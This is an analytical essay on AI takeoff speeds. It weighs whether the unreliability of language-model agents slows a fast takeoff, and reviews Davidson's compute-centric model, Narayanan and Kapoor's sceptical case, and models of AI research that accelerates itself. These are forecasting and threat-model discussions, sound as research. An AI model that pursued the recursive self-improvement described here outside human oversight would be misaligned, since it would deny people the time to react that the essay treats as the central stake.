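# Do the limitations of current language models make a fast AI takeoff less plausible?

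## What takeoff, adoption and reliability mean, and how the argument runs

AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from doing a modest part of human intellectual work to doing all of it and more. A fast takeoff lasts about a year or less, while a slow one takes several years or decades. The speed matters mainly because it determines how much time people have to react. Ten months is too short to pass the laws and complete the safety research that could comfortably be done in twenty years.

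Large language models are programs that learn patterns from enormous amounts of text and then produce text, computer code or instructions to other software. Companies turn them into agents by letting them work through tasks on their own with tools such as a web browser or a database. Agents can do difficult work but can also fail at simple errands for no obvious reason. Some forecasters expect such systems to take over AI research within a few years and then improve very fast. Sceptics think this is unlikely because of these failures and because societies are slow to adopt new technology.

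People on both sides often conflate how fast capability grows with how fast adoption proceeds. Capability is what a model can do at least some of the time, and adoption is the spread of the technology into regular use by people and organisations. Either could be fast while the other is slow.

### How long is a takeoff?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom measured takeoff from human-level machine intelligence to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, a slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. The research group AI Impacts treats this scale as common usage. On it, an eight-month takeoff is moderate, though most people would now call it fast.

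He also gave a simple equation for the process, set out in the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 6*, in which the rate of change in intelligence equals optimisation power divided by recalcitrance. Optimisation power is the effort going into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. After a point Bostrom called crossover, most of the effort comes from the AI itself, and each improvement adds to the effort behind the next. He concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff was likely.

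In 2018, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed using world economic output to define a slow takeoff instead. By his definition, a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. He added a similar condition that an eight-year doubling come before a two-year one. To double in four years, output must grow about 19% a year. At 3% a year, doubling takes more than twenty years, so even Christiano's slow takeoff would be an unprecedented economic upheaval.

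*A slow takeoff might still look fast*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, shows with arithmetic how quickly output can grow in a "slow" takeoff. The calculation assumes that AI can replace human labour perfectly, human output stays at 100, and AI output triples every year.

| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth in the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 101 | |
| 1 | 4 | 104 | 2% |
| 2 | 11 | 111 | 7% |
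| 3 | 33 | 133 | 20% |
| 4 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| 5 | 300 | 400 | 100% |

The first one-year doubling comes in year 5. Total output grew from 101 to 200 over the four years before it, and even slight growth in human output would make that a full doubling. By Christiano's test, this takeoff is therefore slow, even though AI's share of output rose from a tenth to three quarters in three years. The dividing line between slow and fast is roughly a tripling of AI output each year. If AI output quadrupled every year, total output would have grown by only about half in the four years before its first one-year doubling, and the takeoff would count as fast.

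Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI could kill everyone, thinks output is the wrong measure of takeoff. In a 2021 exchange about Christiano's essay, he wrote that he mainly expects growth to stay at around 5% a year until everybody dies. World output would then never double in a year, so Christiano's test would never apply, even though the takeoff would be about as abrupt as possible.

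Tom Davidson's measure, in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023), avoids this problem by leaving output aside. It is the time from AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, to AI that could readily do all of them. Davidson separates this capabilities takeoff from an impact takeoff, in which the economy goes from actually using AI in 20% of tasks to using it in more than 95%. He guesses that the first would take about three years, and that the second would take about ten if the AI does what its makers intend.

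Suppose his three years became ten months, the ten years stayed the same, and getting from human-level AI to superintelligence took another eight months. The same events would be a fast takeoff by Davidson's measure and a moderate one by Bostrom's. They would probably be a slow one by Christiano's, because a world where companies take a decade to put AI to work could easily have four years of 19% growth before any year of 100% growth.

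Scott Alexander, summarising Davidson on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gave a related reason for distrusting the phrase "slow takeoff", which he had used himself. Writers had used it to mean progress without sudden jumps, but such progress can still take only three years.

### Capability and reliability

Reliability is how consistently a model does what it is capable of, and how predictable its failures are. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, took their approach from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, where engineers have had to think about this for decades. They split reliability into four parts:

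- consistency, or whether repeated attempts at the same task come out the same way
- robustness, or whether performance holds up when a user rewords a request or a tool breaks
- predictability, or whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results
- safety, or how much harm the failures do

Their measure of consistency shows how consistency differs from capability. They run an agent several times on each task, take the share of successes p, and score the task (2p − 1)². An agent that always fails a task scores 1, the same as one that always succeeds, and an agent that succeeds half the time scores 0. They average the scores over all tasks.

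Two agents can both succeed 90% of the time and still differ in consistency. If one always succeeds at nine tasks in ten and always fails at the tenth, its consistency is 1. If the other fails at random on one attempt in ten, whatever the task, its consistency is 0.64. A test that reports only average success would rank them equal. But a manager can learn which tasks the first agent fails and let it do the rest unsupervised, whereas somebody has to check everything the second one does. Rabanser and colleagues therefore judge that an agent with a 90% success rate and unpredictable failures may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable as an autonomous system.

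They treat reliability as independent of capability, which seems right only up to a point. An agent that succeeds 99% of the time cannot score below 0.96 on their consistency measure, no matter how its failures are distributed, so enough capability eventually leaves little room for inconsistency. But it doesn't determine how severe the remaining 1% of failures are, or whether anyone can predict them.

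### The sceptical argument

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, have made the fullest case for slow change. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet. It distinguishes four processes: inventing new methods, building products, people and firms deciding to use them, and the wider changes in organisations, laws and habits that large-scale use requires. Other sceptics put more weight on the models' errors. The combined argument that these failures point to a slower takeoff has five premises.

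1. Models fail in ways that their users cannot predict. (This concerns the economy and AI research alike.)
2. Such failures will persist for years, even as capability grows. (Both.)
3. While they persist, people cannot leave models unsupervised where mistakes are costly. (Both.)
4. Work that needs supervision saves less labour, so AI spreads slowly. (The economy.)
5. Capability growth slows in turn, either because slow adoption deprives AI companies of money and of experience from real use (the economy), or because unreliable AI researchers need people to check them (AI research itself).

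If all five hold, a fast takeoff is less plausible than the models' best performances would suggest.

Self-driving is the usual example of failures that persist. Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel in 2025 that he had taken a perfect demonstration ride in a Waymo car around 2014 and thought the technology was very close. He describes a "march of nines" in which getting from 90% to 99% takes as much work as getting to 90% did, and 99.9% takes the same again. His team got through two or three nines in about five years. Even if each nine takes the same amount of work, the later ones could arrive faster than the early ones if the effort going into AI keeps growing or if AI does part of the work.

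Even people who expect a fast takeoff accept a version of this premise. *AI 2027* describes a scenario in which AI automates AI research and soon far surpasses people. In November 2025, the *AI 2027* team joined Narayanan and Kapoor in publishing *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Both camps said they would not be very surprised if AI still could not reliably book a flight on an ordinary website at the end of 2029, because a long tail of rare errors can make a system that does well on average perform worse than any human at its worst. The *AI 2027* team thought developers would probably fix such flaws within ten years, while Narayanan and Kapoor expected it to take much longer.

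The steps from unpredictable failure to slow adoption are more open to dispute. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, argues that the most aggressive users set the pace of adoption and that sceptics focus too much on the most careful ones. Doctors and lawyers began using chatbots for their work without waiting for hospitals or law firms to approve. This is a good argument against the claim that AI spreads slowly, but it has less force against the claim about supervision, since a doctor who asks a chatbot to check a treatment plan still reads the answer and decides.

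The argument depends most on the fifth premise. Without it, the argument shows that adoption will be slow, but not how fast capabilities will grow. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge this in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, where they write that they expect slow effects even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly, and that neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's view of their thesis.

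Narayanan and Kapoor argue that slow adoption can also slow progress in capability. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, needed only hours, because losing a game does no harm. Self-driving cars also improved through practice and correction, but this took over two decades, since no company could responsibly put a fleet of cars that drove badly on the road to collect data. If AI has to learn most valuable work by doing it, then the harm its errors could cause limits how fast it can learn. For this reason, Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone working only in a laboratory can build AI that matches top humans across the board.

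### A takeoff inside a few companies

The main reply is that a takeoff could happen inside a handful of AI companies while most offices and factories carry on much as before. The AI Futures Project points out that these companies face little regulation, know how to use AI better than anyone, and can put a new model to work as soon as they have it. Davidson likewise expects AI to automate much of AI research before it automates the same share of the wider economy, with little delay between AI becoming able to do research tasks and being used for them.

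Ajeya Cotra's *Not all short timelines are created equal* compares how two views of takeoff would look from outside. On the classic fast view, AI becomes vastly superhuman within months of fully automating its own research. Batteries, robots and materials hardly improve during those months, and the visible changes then come all at once. On the slower view, AI must also automate the physical work needed to produce AI before the feedback loop becomes strong, but the world still becomes unrecognisable within years.

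The reply answers the objection about slow adoption well, but it does much less to answer the one about unreliable AI researchers, because a company that uses its own model immediately also gets the model's mistakes immediately. The *AI 2027* writers concede part of this in the joint statement. They agree that while AI can do only some of the research, the remaining steps limit the overall pace, so progress speeds up but not dramatically. They expect a dramatic speedup once AI does all of the research. The disagreement about takeoff is therefore largely about whether AI can become reliable enough to do research without people, and whether it can do so without long practice in the outside world.

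### Which evidence bears on which premise

In slides for a World Bank talk, Narayanan pairs each stage of a technology's progress with a different kind of measurement. Benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems, measure progress in methods. Uplift studies, in which professionals do realistic work with and without AI, measure progress in products. Surveys track early adoption, and economic indicators track the slower changes in firms and institutions. A measure of capability, such as a benchmark score, is therefore weak evidence about adoption, and vice versa.

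The claims in the sceptical argument also need different kinds of evidence. Tests that repeat the same task many times help show whether failures are unpredictable, and comparing successive models on those tests helps show whether the failures will persist. Evidence on the need for supervision comes from calculating how errors add up over a long task and from trials that measure how much time people spend checking. Evidence on the pace of adoption comes from the history of electricity and computers and from present-day surveys.

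Adoption figures do little to decide between the two camps, however, because both expect AI to spread gradually until it can do nearly everything people do. Telling them apart requires evidence from AI research itself, namely measurements of how much AI speeds up work inside AI companies and growth models that estimate whether such a speed-up would compound or fade. Narayanan and Kapoor have written that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this becomes more likely if AI systems start to improve themselves.

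## Davidson's 2023 model of the path from partial to full automation

Davidson's three-year estimate comes from a model of how fast companies can scale up the training of their largest AI systems. He presented it in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) while working for Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder. The research group Epoch AI coded the model and introduced a website where anyone can change its inputs (*An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*).

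The model works like a journey-time calculation. The distance is how much more computing power it takes to train AI that could do all cognitive tasks than AI that could do 20% of them. The speed is how fast that computing power grows, and it rises along the way because AI does more and more of the research.

### What "could readily automate" means

Davidson's model weights each task by how much people earned from it in 2020. The full *Takeoff speeds report* classes any part of a job as cognitive if somebody could do it remotely or if the brain does it. For example, working out why a boiler has failed is a cognitive part of a plumber's job, but turning the wrench isn't.

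AI can "readily" perform a task if the necessary engineering and workflow changes would be profitable and organisations could finish them within a year by making them a priority. Automating the task also requires enough chips to run AI in place of everyone who does it. For example, if people write a billion emails a day, AI must be able to write more than a billion equally useful ones.

AI counts even if nobody uses it. At the 20% mark, it could add about $10 trillion a year to the world economy, because roughly half of that $100 trillion economy goes to labour and a fifth of that half is $10 trillion. Davidson put the AI of 2023 below 1%. He calls the choice of 20% fairly arbitrary, but a single success such as self-driving could account for 5%, and at 50% AI might already be transforming the economy.

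### How wide the gap is

Davidson measures the distance from partial to full automation in effective compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If the algorithms of 2025 get ten times as much out of each operation as those of 2020, one operation in 2025 counts as ten in 2020.

Davidson assumes that, with enough operations, even 2020 algorithms could have trained AI to do every cognitive task. His central guess is that this would have taken 10³⁶ operations, when the largest training run at the time had used about 3 × 10²⁴. He guesses 10³² for AI that could do 20% of tasks. That is 10,000 times fewer, and he thinks any ratio from 10 to 100 million is plausible.

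The evidence for this number is thin, as Davidson acknowledges. OpenAI's GPT-3 took about 300 times as much computing power to train as GPT-2. He guesses that two more improvements of that size might take AI from 20% to 100%, which would make the gap about 90,000. Brain size suggests a much smaller gap. A 10% larger brain is associated with about five extra IQ points, so a very speculative extrapolation gives a gain of 120 points for a brain ten times larger. A model ten times larger takes perhaps 100 times as much computing power to train, so the gap would be about 100.

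The brain comparison treats intelligence as a single scale, but AI's abilities are much more uneven. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson points out that machines may have taken over more than 80% of the cognitive work people did in 1700, mostly in farming, using methods that are far from able to do all of it. AI could likewise automate 20% of cognitive work by exploiting its particular strengths and still be very far from automating the rest. But one reason to expect a narrow gap between 20% and full automation is that the tasks within a job are closely interconnected, so AI that can take over a fifth of the job without a major reorganisation may be nearly good enough to take over the rest.

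The figure of 10,000 is a compromise between these arguments, and I don't think any of them would persuade someone who started with a very different number.

### Crossing the gap

The effective compute of the largest training run is the product of three things:

effective compute = efficiency of algorithms × operations per dollar × dollars spent

Davidson expects investment to jump once AI could readily automate about 6% of tasks, a moment he calls "wake up". After that, in his model, the efficiency of algorithms doubles about every 2.2 years. World spending on AI computing doubles about every three years, and operations per dollar initially double at about the same rate. The share of the world's AI chips used for the largest training run also rises quickly until it reaches a ceiling.

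Together these make effective compute grow roughly fivefold a year at first and two-and-a-half-fold a year after the ceiling is reached. The average is a little over threefold a year, so a 10,000-fold gap takes eight years to cross.

If growth is constant, the number of years needed to cross the gap is log(gap) ÷ log(yearly growth factor). At tenfold growth a year, a gap of 10,000 takes four years to cross, because 10,000 is 10 × 10 × 10 × 10. The same gap takes 5.7 years at fivefold growth and two years at hundredfold growth. Davidson thinks growth during takeoff will probably exceed fivefold a year and could reach hundredfold.

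Now suppose AI does half the research tasks. Researchers can then spend all their time on the other half, so research goes twice as fast. In general, if AI does a share x of the tasks, research speeds up by a factor of 1/(1 − x). Suppose also that each tenfold increase in effective compute lets AI do another 20% of research tasks, and that all growth in effective compute speeds up with research.

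| Effective compute, relative to the start | Research tasks AI does | Years at constant growth | Years when AI speeds up research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 20% to 40% | 1 | 0.7 |
| 10 to 100 | 40% to 60% | 1 | 0.5 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 60% to 80% | 1 | 0.3 |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 80% to 100% | 1 | 0.1 |
| Whole gap | | 4 | 1.6 |

The length of each step in years equals the average share of tasks still left to people during that step. In the first step, that share falls from 80% to 60%, an average of 70%, so the step takes 0.7 years. The whole path from partial to full automation is 2.5 times faster than it would be at constant growth, which is about the speedup Davidson finds in his simulations.

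In Davidson's full model, research on algorithms also needs computing power for experiments, which can hold it back however many AI researchers there are. Ideas also get harder to find, and each doubling of cumulative spending on algorithms yields only about 1.25 doublings in efficiency. But a company can run far more AI workers than it ever had human ones. Davidson's best guess is therefore that automating half of all tasks could raise output as much as eightfold, compared with a doubling under the simple rule.

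### The estimates

| Version of the calculation | Years from 20% to 100% |
|---|---|
| Simple calculation, research by people only | 8 |
| Full model, research by people only | 12 |
| Full model, with AI doing part of the research | 5 |
| Median of 10,000 simulations with varied inputs | 2.9 |

The median takeoff in the simulations is shorter than in the best-guess run, partly because Davidson discarded combinations of inputs that implied AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy. That cut the typical gap from 10,000 to about 2,000. Takeoff took less than 0.8 years in a tenth of the simulations and more than 12.5 years in another tenth. The website's *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives slightly different results, with a median takeoff of 3.6 years and full automation in 2045 rather than the 2043 in Davidson's summary.

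Davidson then used his judgement to adjust the results, keeping a median of three years but widening the range, with a 10% chance of less than four months and a 10% chance of more than twenty years. He gave a fast takeoff, meaning one of under a year, about a 25% chance. If takeoff is measured from when AI could automate 20% of AI research, his median is five years. That period starts earlier because he expects AI to automate research first.

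### Where unreliable models would enter

Unreliability could raise the requirement for every milestone. If an expert has to check each answer and checking costs as much as doing the work, the AI isn't profitable to use, however well it does on exams. But if the requirements for 20% and 100% automation rise by the same factor, the gap between them stays at a factor of 10,000, so takeoff starts later but doesn't necessarily last much longer. In Davidson's simulations, a higher requirement does lengthen takeoff somewhat. When he lowered the median requirement for full automation from about 10³⁶ to 10³¹, the median takeoff fell from 2.9 years to 1.7, partly because companies would still have many spare chips to move into the largest training run. On this reading, the failures of current models are mostly evidence that takeoff hasn't begun.

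Unreliability could also widen the gap. Davidson lists tasks where mistakes do little harm, or where people can easily verify the answer, among those that AI may master early. He gives driving as an example of the opposite. How much a wider gap matters depends on which tasks cause it. If the last fifth of research tasks in the worked example needs a thousandfold increase in effective compute instead of a tenfold one, the crossing takes 1.8 years instead of 1.6, because AI is already doing most of the research by then. If the same obstacle comes between 20% and 40% automation, the crossing takes three years.

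The online model's code derives the requirements for the easiest tasks from the size of the gap. Making the hardest tasks a thousand times harder, while holding the 20% requirement fixed, therefore also makes the first few per cent easier and brings the investor "wake-up" forward by about two and a half years. There is no obvious reason to expect this link in the real world.

The last possibility is a longer lag between developing AI and using it. In the model, AI takes over a task as soon as it readily could, and the people who did that task move straight to others. Davidson allows for a lag outside the model by expecting takeoff to last about 30% longer than in the simulations. He expects only a short lag in AI research and chip production, because regulation is lighter and there are no distrustful customers. He also thinks delays in moving workers to new tasks matter less in research,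 since AI might replace truck drivers altogether but will probably take over research jobs only piece by piece.

Somebody inside the company may still have to check the AI's work, though. If checking uses up half the time that AI saves, the crossing in the worked example takes 2.8 years, compared with four years without AI.

### Kannegieter's objections

Trent Kannegieter accepts that better AI would bring more investment and faster research. His *Review Report of Davidson on Takeoff Speeds 2023* gives five reasons why the process should take longer than Davidson estimates.

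The objection closest to the sceptical argument concerns common sense. Kannegieter argues that models like those of 2020 learn correlations and fail in unfamiliar situations, so more computing power alone will never make them reliable enough for work where mistakes could be catastrophic. He expects them to help workers but not replace them until someone finds a new method. Davidson replies that abstract reasoning may come with scale, since a model that understands causes is better at predicting text it hasn't seen. He agrees that full automation might need new algorithms, for memory, for example, and that this could cause significant delay.

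Some of Kannegieter's evidence is now out of date. He cited a set of visual puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, on which the best program had scored 31% and people averaged 84%. In December 2024 the ARC Prize, which runs the test, announced that OpenAI's o3 model had scored 87.5% when given a large amount of computing power. That result is good evidence against the claim that such systems cannot generalise, but much weaker evidence against the claim about catastrophic mistakes, because the score is an average and a wrong answer to a puzzle does no harm.

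Kannegieter also thinks Davidson overestimates how much automation will raise economic output, and therefore how much money will be reinvested in AI. A bank might replace a trader who earns $100,000 and brings in $150,000 with a program that brings in $140,000 and draws no salary. The bank's profit would rise even though output fell. Cheap, mediocre AI could therefore reach 20% automation early and still be far from 100%, which is another way unreliability could widen the gap. Davidson conceded that his assumptions about output were unrealistic. He didn't think this mattered much, because the important factor is the share of output that people invest in AI, unless slow growth also makes investors slower to recognize AI's potential.

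Another objection is that the model may understate how much researchers duplicate each other's work, which keeps twice as many researchers from making twice as much progress. Davidson assumes by default that doubling research effort increases progress about 1.6-fold. Kannegieter cites an estimate that it would take 2,060 more researchers to double the impact of the first ten, and calculates that a larger penalty for duplicated work would delay full automation from 2040 to 2045. Davidson answered that such estimates partly reflect rising salaries and less able recruits, neither of which applies to copies of an AI. He added that if the penalty is severe, companies can run fewer AI researchers at higher speed.

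I think this objection is partly right, because running AIs faster doesn't stop rival companies from making the same discovery twice. Trammell (2026) explains in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that a second copy of the same blueprint is almost worthless, whereas a second factory can double the output of goods.

Davidson's equation does not include data, and Kannegieter expects training data to get worse as AI-written text fills the web, copyright owners sue and publishers withdraw their archives. Davidson agreed with the direction of this argument but thought text generated for training might be better than random web pages. He lists the omission of data among the model's limitations and notes that data could make takeoff slower or faster, depending on how quickly companies can get more of it.

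Finally, a Chinese invasion of Taiwan could stop production at TSMC, which makes about 90% of the world's most advanced chips. Kannegieter estimates a setback of around 20 months. He cites an April 2023 survey in which scholars of international relations put the chance of an attack within a year at almost 24% on average. No attack came that year. An invasion is still possible, but it would mainly affect when takeoff happens. It would lengthen the takeoff itself only if it came partway through, and even then work on algorithms could continue with existing chips.

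### How the inputs have fared since 2023

Spending is the model input that is easiest to check against later events. When Davidson wrote, annual investment in AI was in the tens of billions of dollars, and it has since reached the hundreds of billions. He had tied such a surge to AI that could readily automate 6% of tasks. Nobody measures that share, so it is hard to tell whether AI reached the threshold or investors increased spending before it did.

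Davidson says his model's lack of any explicit treatment of firms' incentives is a significant weakness. The surge therefore doesn't confirm an explanation of why companies invest, since the model doesn't offer one. Epoch AI later built another model, GATE. Greenblatt reviewed it and thought it represented how revenue from automation pays for more chip factories better than Davidson's model did.

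Davidson also expected that letting a model work longer on each problem could partly replace a larger training run. He thought this might reduce the training needed for full automation by a factor of 10 to 1,000. The leading companies have relied heavily on this method since late 2024, so he was right about its importance, but the size of the reduction is still unknown.

Davidson assumed that algorithmic efficiency had been doubling every two and a half years, which was cautious even at the time, since most measurements in particular fields suggested one to two years. He estimated that a faster rate would bring full automation forward by two to five years and also shorten the takeoff.

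The two inputs that most affect the length of takeoff are the compute required for full automation and the size of the gap between that and the compute required for partial automation. Events haven't tested either input, and neither can be inferred from growth in spending, which only shows how fast companies are scaling up.

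## Models of AI research that speeds itself up

In Davidson's 2023 model, spending grows while chips and algorithms improve. In later work, he and his co-authors kept the number of chips fixed and estimated how far AI could advance through better software alone, meaning everything except the hardware, including training methods, data and the tools that surround a finished model. In a software intelligence explosion, AI improves its own software at an accelerating rate. This wouldn't require waiting for new chip factories, which makes it the most plausible route to a takeoff lasting less than a year.

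In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, written for the research organisation Forethought, Eth and Davidson (2025) consider what would happen once AI could do every task in AI research. Training a model takes much more computing power than running it, so a company could use its training chips to run many copies. They estimated hundreds of thousands of copies for the leading models of early 2025 and expected millions within a few years. The first AI that could do all the research might need thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thinking, in which case ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand experts. But that time would fall quickly as software improved. They guess that the efficiency of AI software, which had been doubling about every six months, might then double every month or two.

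That would be a one-off jump. Whether progress goes on accelerating afterwards depends on how fast the remaining ideas get harder to find.

### When each doubling is faster than the last

The key quantity is the returns to research, r, which is the number of times software quality doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) count an improvement as one doubling if it is as useful as running twice as many copies of the AI on the same chips.

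Suppose r is 1 and researchers have done 100 units of work. To double the software's quality, they must bring the total to 200, which takes another 100 units. The next doubling takes 200 units and the one after that takes 400. For any value of r, each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the previous one.

With a fixed number of human researchers, every doubling would therefore take longer than the last. But if AI does the research, doubling the quality of the software also doubles the amount of research done each month. The time for each doubling, relative to the previous one, is then:

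2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last and progress accelerates. If r is below 1, progress slows down.

| r | Work for each doubling, relative to the previous one | Time for each doubling, relative to the previous one | Time for ten doublings, if the first takes 1 month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2.38 | 1.19 | 25 months |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 10 months |
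| 1.2 | 1.78 | 0.89 | 6.3 months |
| 2 | 1.41 | 0.71 | 3.3 months |

Ten doublings, which make software about a thousand times better, take about half a year at r = 1.2 and two years at r = 0.8. Even what Eth and Davidson call a "fizzle" can therefore produce a great deal of progress if the first doubling is fast enough.

### Estimating r

Researchers estimate r by dividing the growth rate of an algorithm's efficiency by the growth rate of the effort to improve it. For example, Eth and Davidson cite a study of many kinds of algorithm in which the median efficiency gain was 28% a year. The number of programmers and computer science graduates in the United States grew by about 7% a year, so r is 4. They advise treating this figure with extra caution, because counting all programmers is a poor way to measure work on particular algorithms.

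The best data come from computer vision, where Epoch AI estimated r at 1.4. Its estimates for other fields range from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for automated problem solvers. None of these programs is a language model, and their developers had more computing power every year. Davidson and Houlden therefore start from 1.4 and adjust it.

| Adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting point: computer vision | 1.4 |
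| More efficient training also allows more capable models | 2.8 |
| Developers also improve models after the main training, for example with better tools | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get larger machines that open up new, easy ideas | 1.7 |
| Researchers use up easier ideas before AI can do all the research | 1.2 |

Most of these adjustments are larger than the gap between 1.2 and 1, so a modest mistake in any of them could change the conclusion. The first, for instance, doubles r, as a compromise between small machine-learning experiments, which suggest multiplying by 1.7, and studies of human productivity, which suggest 2.5. Without it, the other adjustments would lower r to about 0.6.

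Davidson and Houlden allow for this with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, spreading the probability evenly on a logarithmic scale. That puts about 60% of the probability above 1, so their 60% chance that progress accelerates follows from the range they chose. Eth and Davidson's best guess, after allowing for fixed hardware, was a range of about 0.5 to 2.

### How much progress in a year

Davidson and Houlden draw values at random for r and two other main inputs, each from its own range, and simulate what happens after AI takes over all AI research.

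| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to research, r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software, in years of AI progress at recent rates | 6 | 11 | 16 |

The initial speed-up comes from replacing each researcher with 30 equally able copies of an AI, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. This gives the company 900 times as much research labour, but much less than 900 times the progress, because the copies share the same chips and duplicate some of each other's work. Five surveyed AI researchers gave estimates that imply a speed-up of 10 when they considered the total and 28 when they considered each source of gains separately. A simple economic model gives 15. Davidson and Houlden chose a cautious median of 8, partly because weaker AI would already have made the easiest improvements.

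The distance to the limits of software is the least certain of the three. A person's brain performs perhaps 10²⁴ operations in thirty years of learning. If the first AI to do all AI research took 10²⁸ operations to train, its training would have to become 10,000 times more efficient just to match human learning. Davidson and Houlden think software could then become another 10,000 to 10 billion times more efficient, because human learning is far from optimal. For example, people don't live long enough to train their brains fully, and signals in the brain travel slowly. No one has seen improvements on this scale. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that the computing power needed to match GPT-2 fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026.

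A fourth, less important input measures how poorly research divides among people working at the same time. At its median value, suddenly doubling the workforce makes progress only 1.23 times as fast. Including this input weakens the effect of r, whether r is above or below 1. Ten doublings take 8.6 times as long as the first at r = 1.2, rather than 6.3 times in the simple version, and about 13 times as long at r = 0.8, rather than 25.

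The simulations give these probabilities:

| AI progress at recent rates | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least 10 years' worth | about 20% | about 10% |

Davidson and Houlden assume that half of recent AI progress came from software and half from more computing power. With the chips fixed, three years of overall progress therefore takes six years' worth of software progress. If software improved eight times as fast as before for a year, without further acceleration, AI would make four years of overall progress. So the three-year result depends mainly on the initial speed-up. But ten years of progress in one year requires r to stay above 1 for a long time and the limits of software to be far away.

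Three years of progress is a lot. It took about that long to get from GPT-2, which mostly produced rambling text, to ChatGPT, and about as long to get from ChatGPT to o3. Here, progress would start from AI that can already do the work of AI researchers.

However, these simulations start only when AI can do all AI research, when a takeoff is already under way. A takeoff that took three years to reach that point would not count as fast, even if an explosion followed. Davidson and Houlden also ran a version in which AI's contribution builds up over five years. In that version, the chance of ten years of progress in one year rises to about 30%, mainly because the simulation starts when more of the easy ideas are still available.

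### Do experiments set a ceiling?

If the number of AI researchers multiplies and the number of chips for experiments doesn't, the researchers may spend most of their time waiting for results.

How much this matters depends on how well extra thinking can make up for a shortage of experiments. Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution. If it is above 1, more of one input can make up for a shortage of the other, but if it is below 1, the scarce input puts a ceiling on output. Suppose labour and computing power are equally important, and a company gets 900 times as much labour with the same chips.

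| Elasticity of substitution | Increase in research output |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 1 | 30 times |
| 2 | 240 times |

At 0.5, even an unlimited number of AI researchers could only double output. Davidson and Houlden assume an elasticity of exactly 1.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily labour can replace computing power in AI research. They collected data on wages, staff numbers and computing costs at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to staff over this period, and the companies responded by using far more of it per employee. From the size of this response, Whitfill and Wu estimate an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which means that labour can easily replace computing power.

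Whitfill and Wu then repeated the calculation, assuming that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest current models. Those models have grown so quickly that the cost of one such experiment has risen faster than wages. This assumption gives an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra researchers are useless without extra experiments. If the elasticity is zero, an explosion would be possible only if good ideas became easier to find as software improved. Whitfill and Wu find this implausible, since it would mean that a fixed team of human researchers could also set off an explosion.

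The data are too weak to decide between the two estimates. They include only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company, in every year, used a third as much computing power for research as for training. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate that OpenAI used nine times as much computing power for experiments as for final training runs in 2024. Assuming the wrong ratio would not matter if the true ratio had stayed constant, but there is little evidence that it did.

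Eth and Davidson offer several ways around the shortage. One is that better algorithms reduce the computation each experiment needs, so a company could run more experiments on the same chips. This works only if the experiments stay the same size. If researchers always have to test ideas on models near the frontier, those models grow as algorithms improve, and the number of experiments doesn't change.

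Researchers could also run small experiments and extrapolate to larger ones. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. But people already do this, so it would relieve the bottleneck during an intelligence explosion only if AI kept getting better at it.

Davidson and Houlden give the most convincing reply. They point out that growth in computing power hasn't increased the number of near-frontier experiments that companies can run, because the frontier has moved just as fast, yet algorithms still improved rapidly. This suggests that progress doesn't require a growing number of large experiments, though it doesn't show what would happen if the research workforce grew 900-fold instead of doubling or tripling each year.

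### Training runs take months

Companies often spend several months training a leading model. If each generation of AI has to train the next from scratch, research can't go faster than the training runs.

Eth and Davidson reply that companies could spend part of each efficiency gain on shorter runs. If training became 30 times more efficient, a company could cut a two-month run to 20 days and still train a model with ten times as much effective compute. Davidson and Houlden tested this by requiring the length of training to halve whenever the pace of progress doubled. Their rough central estimate is that software then has to double six times, instead of five, before the pace doubles, and their probabilities hardly change.

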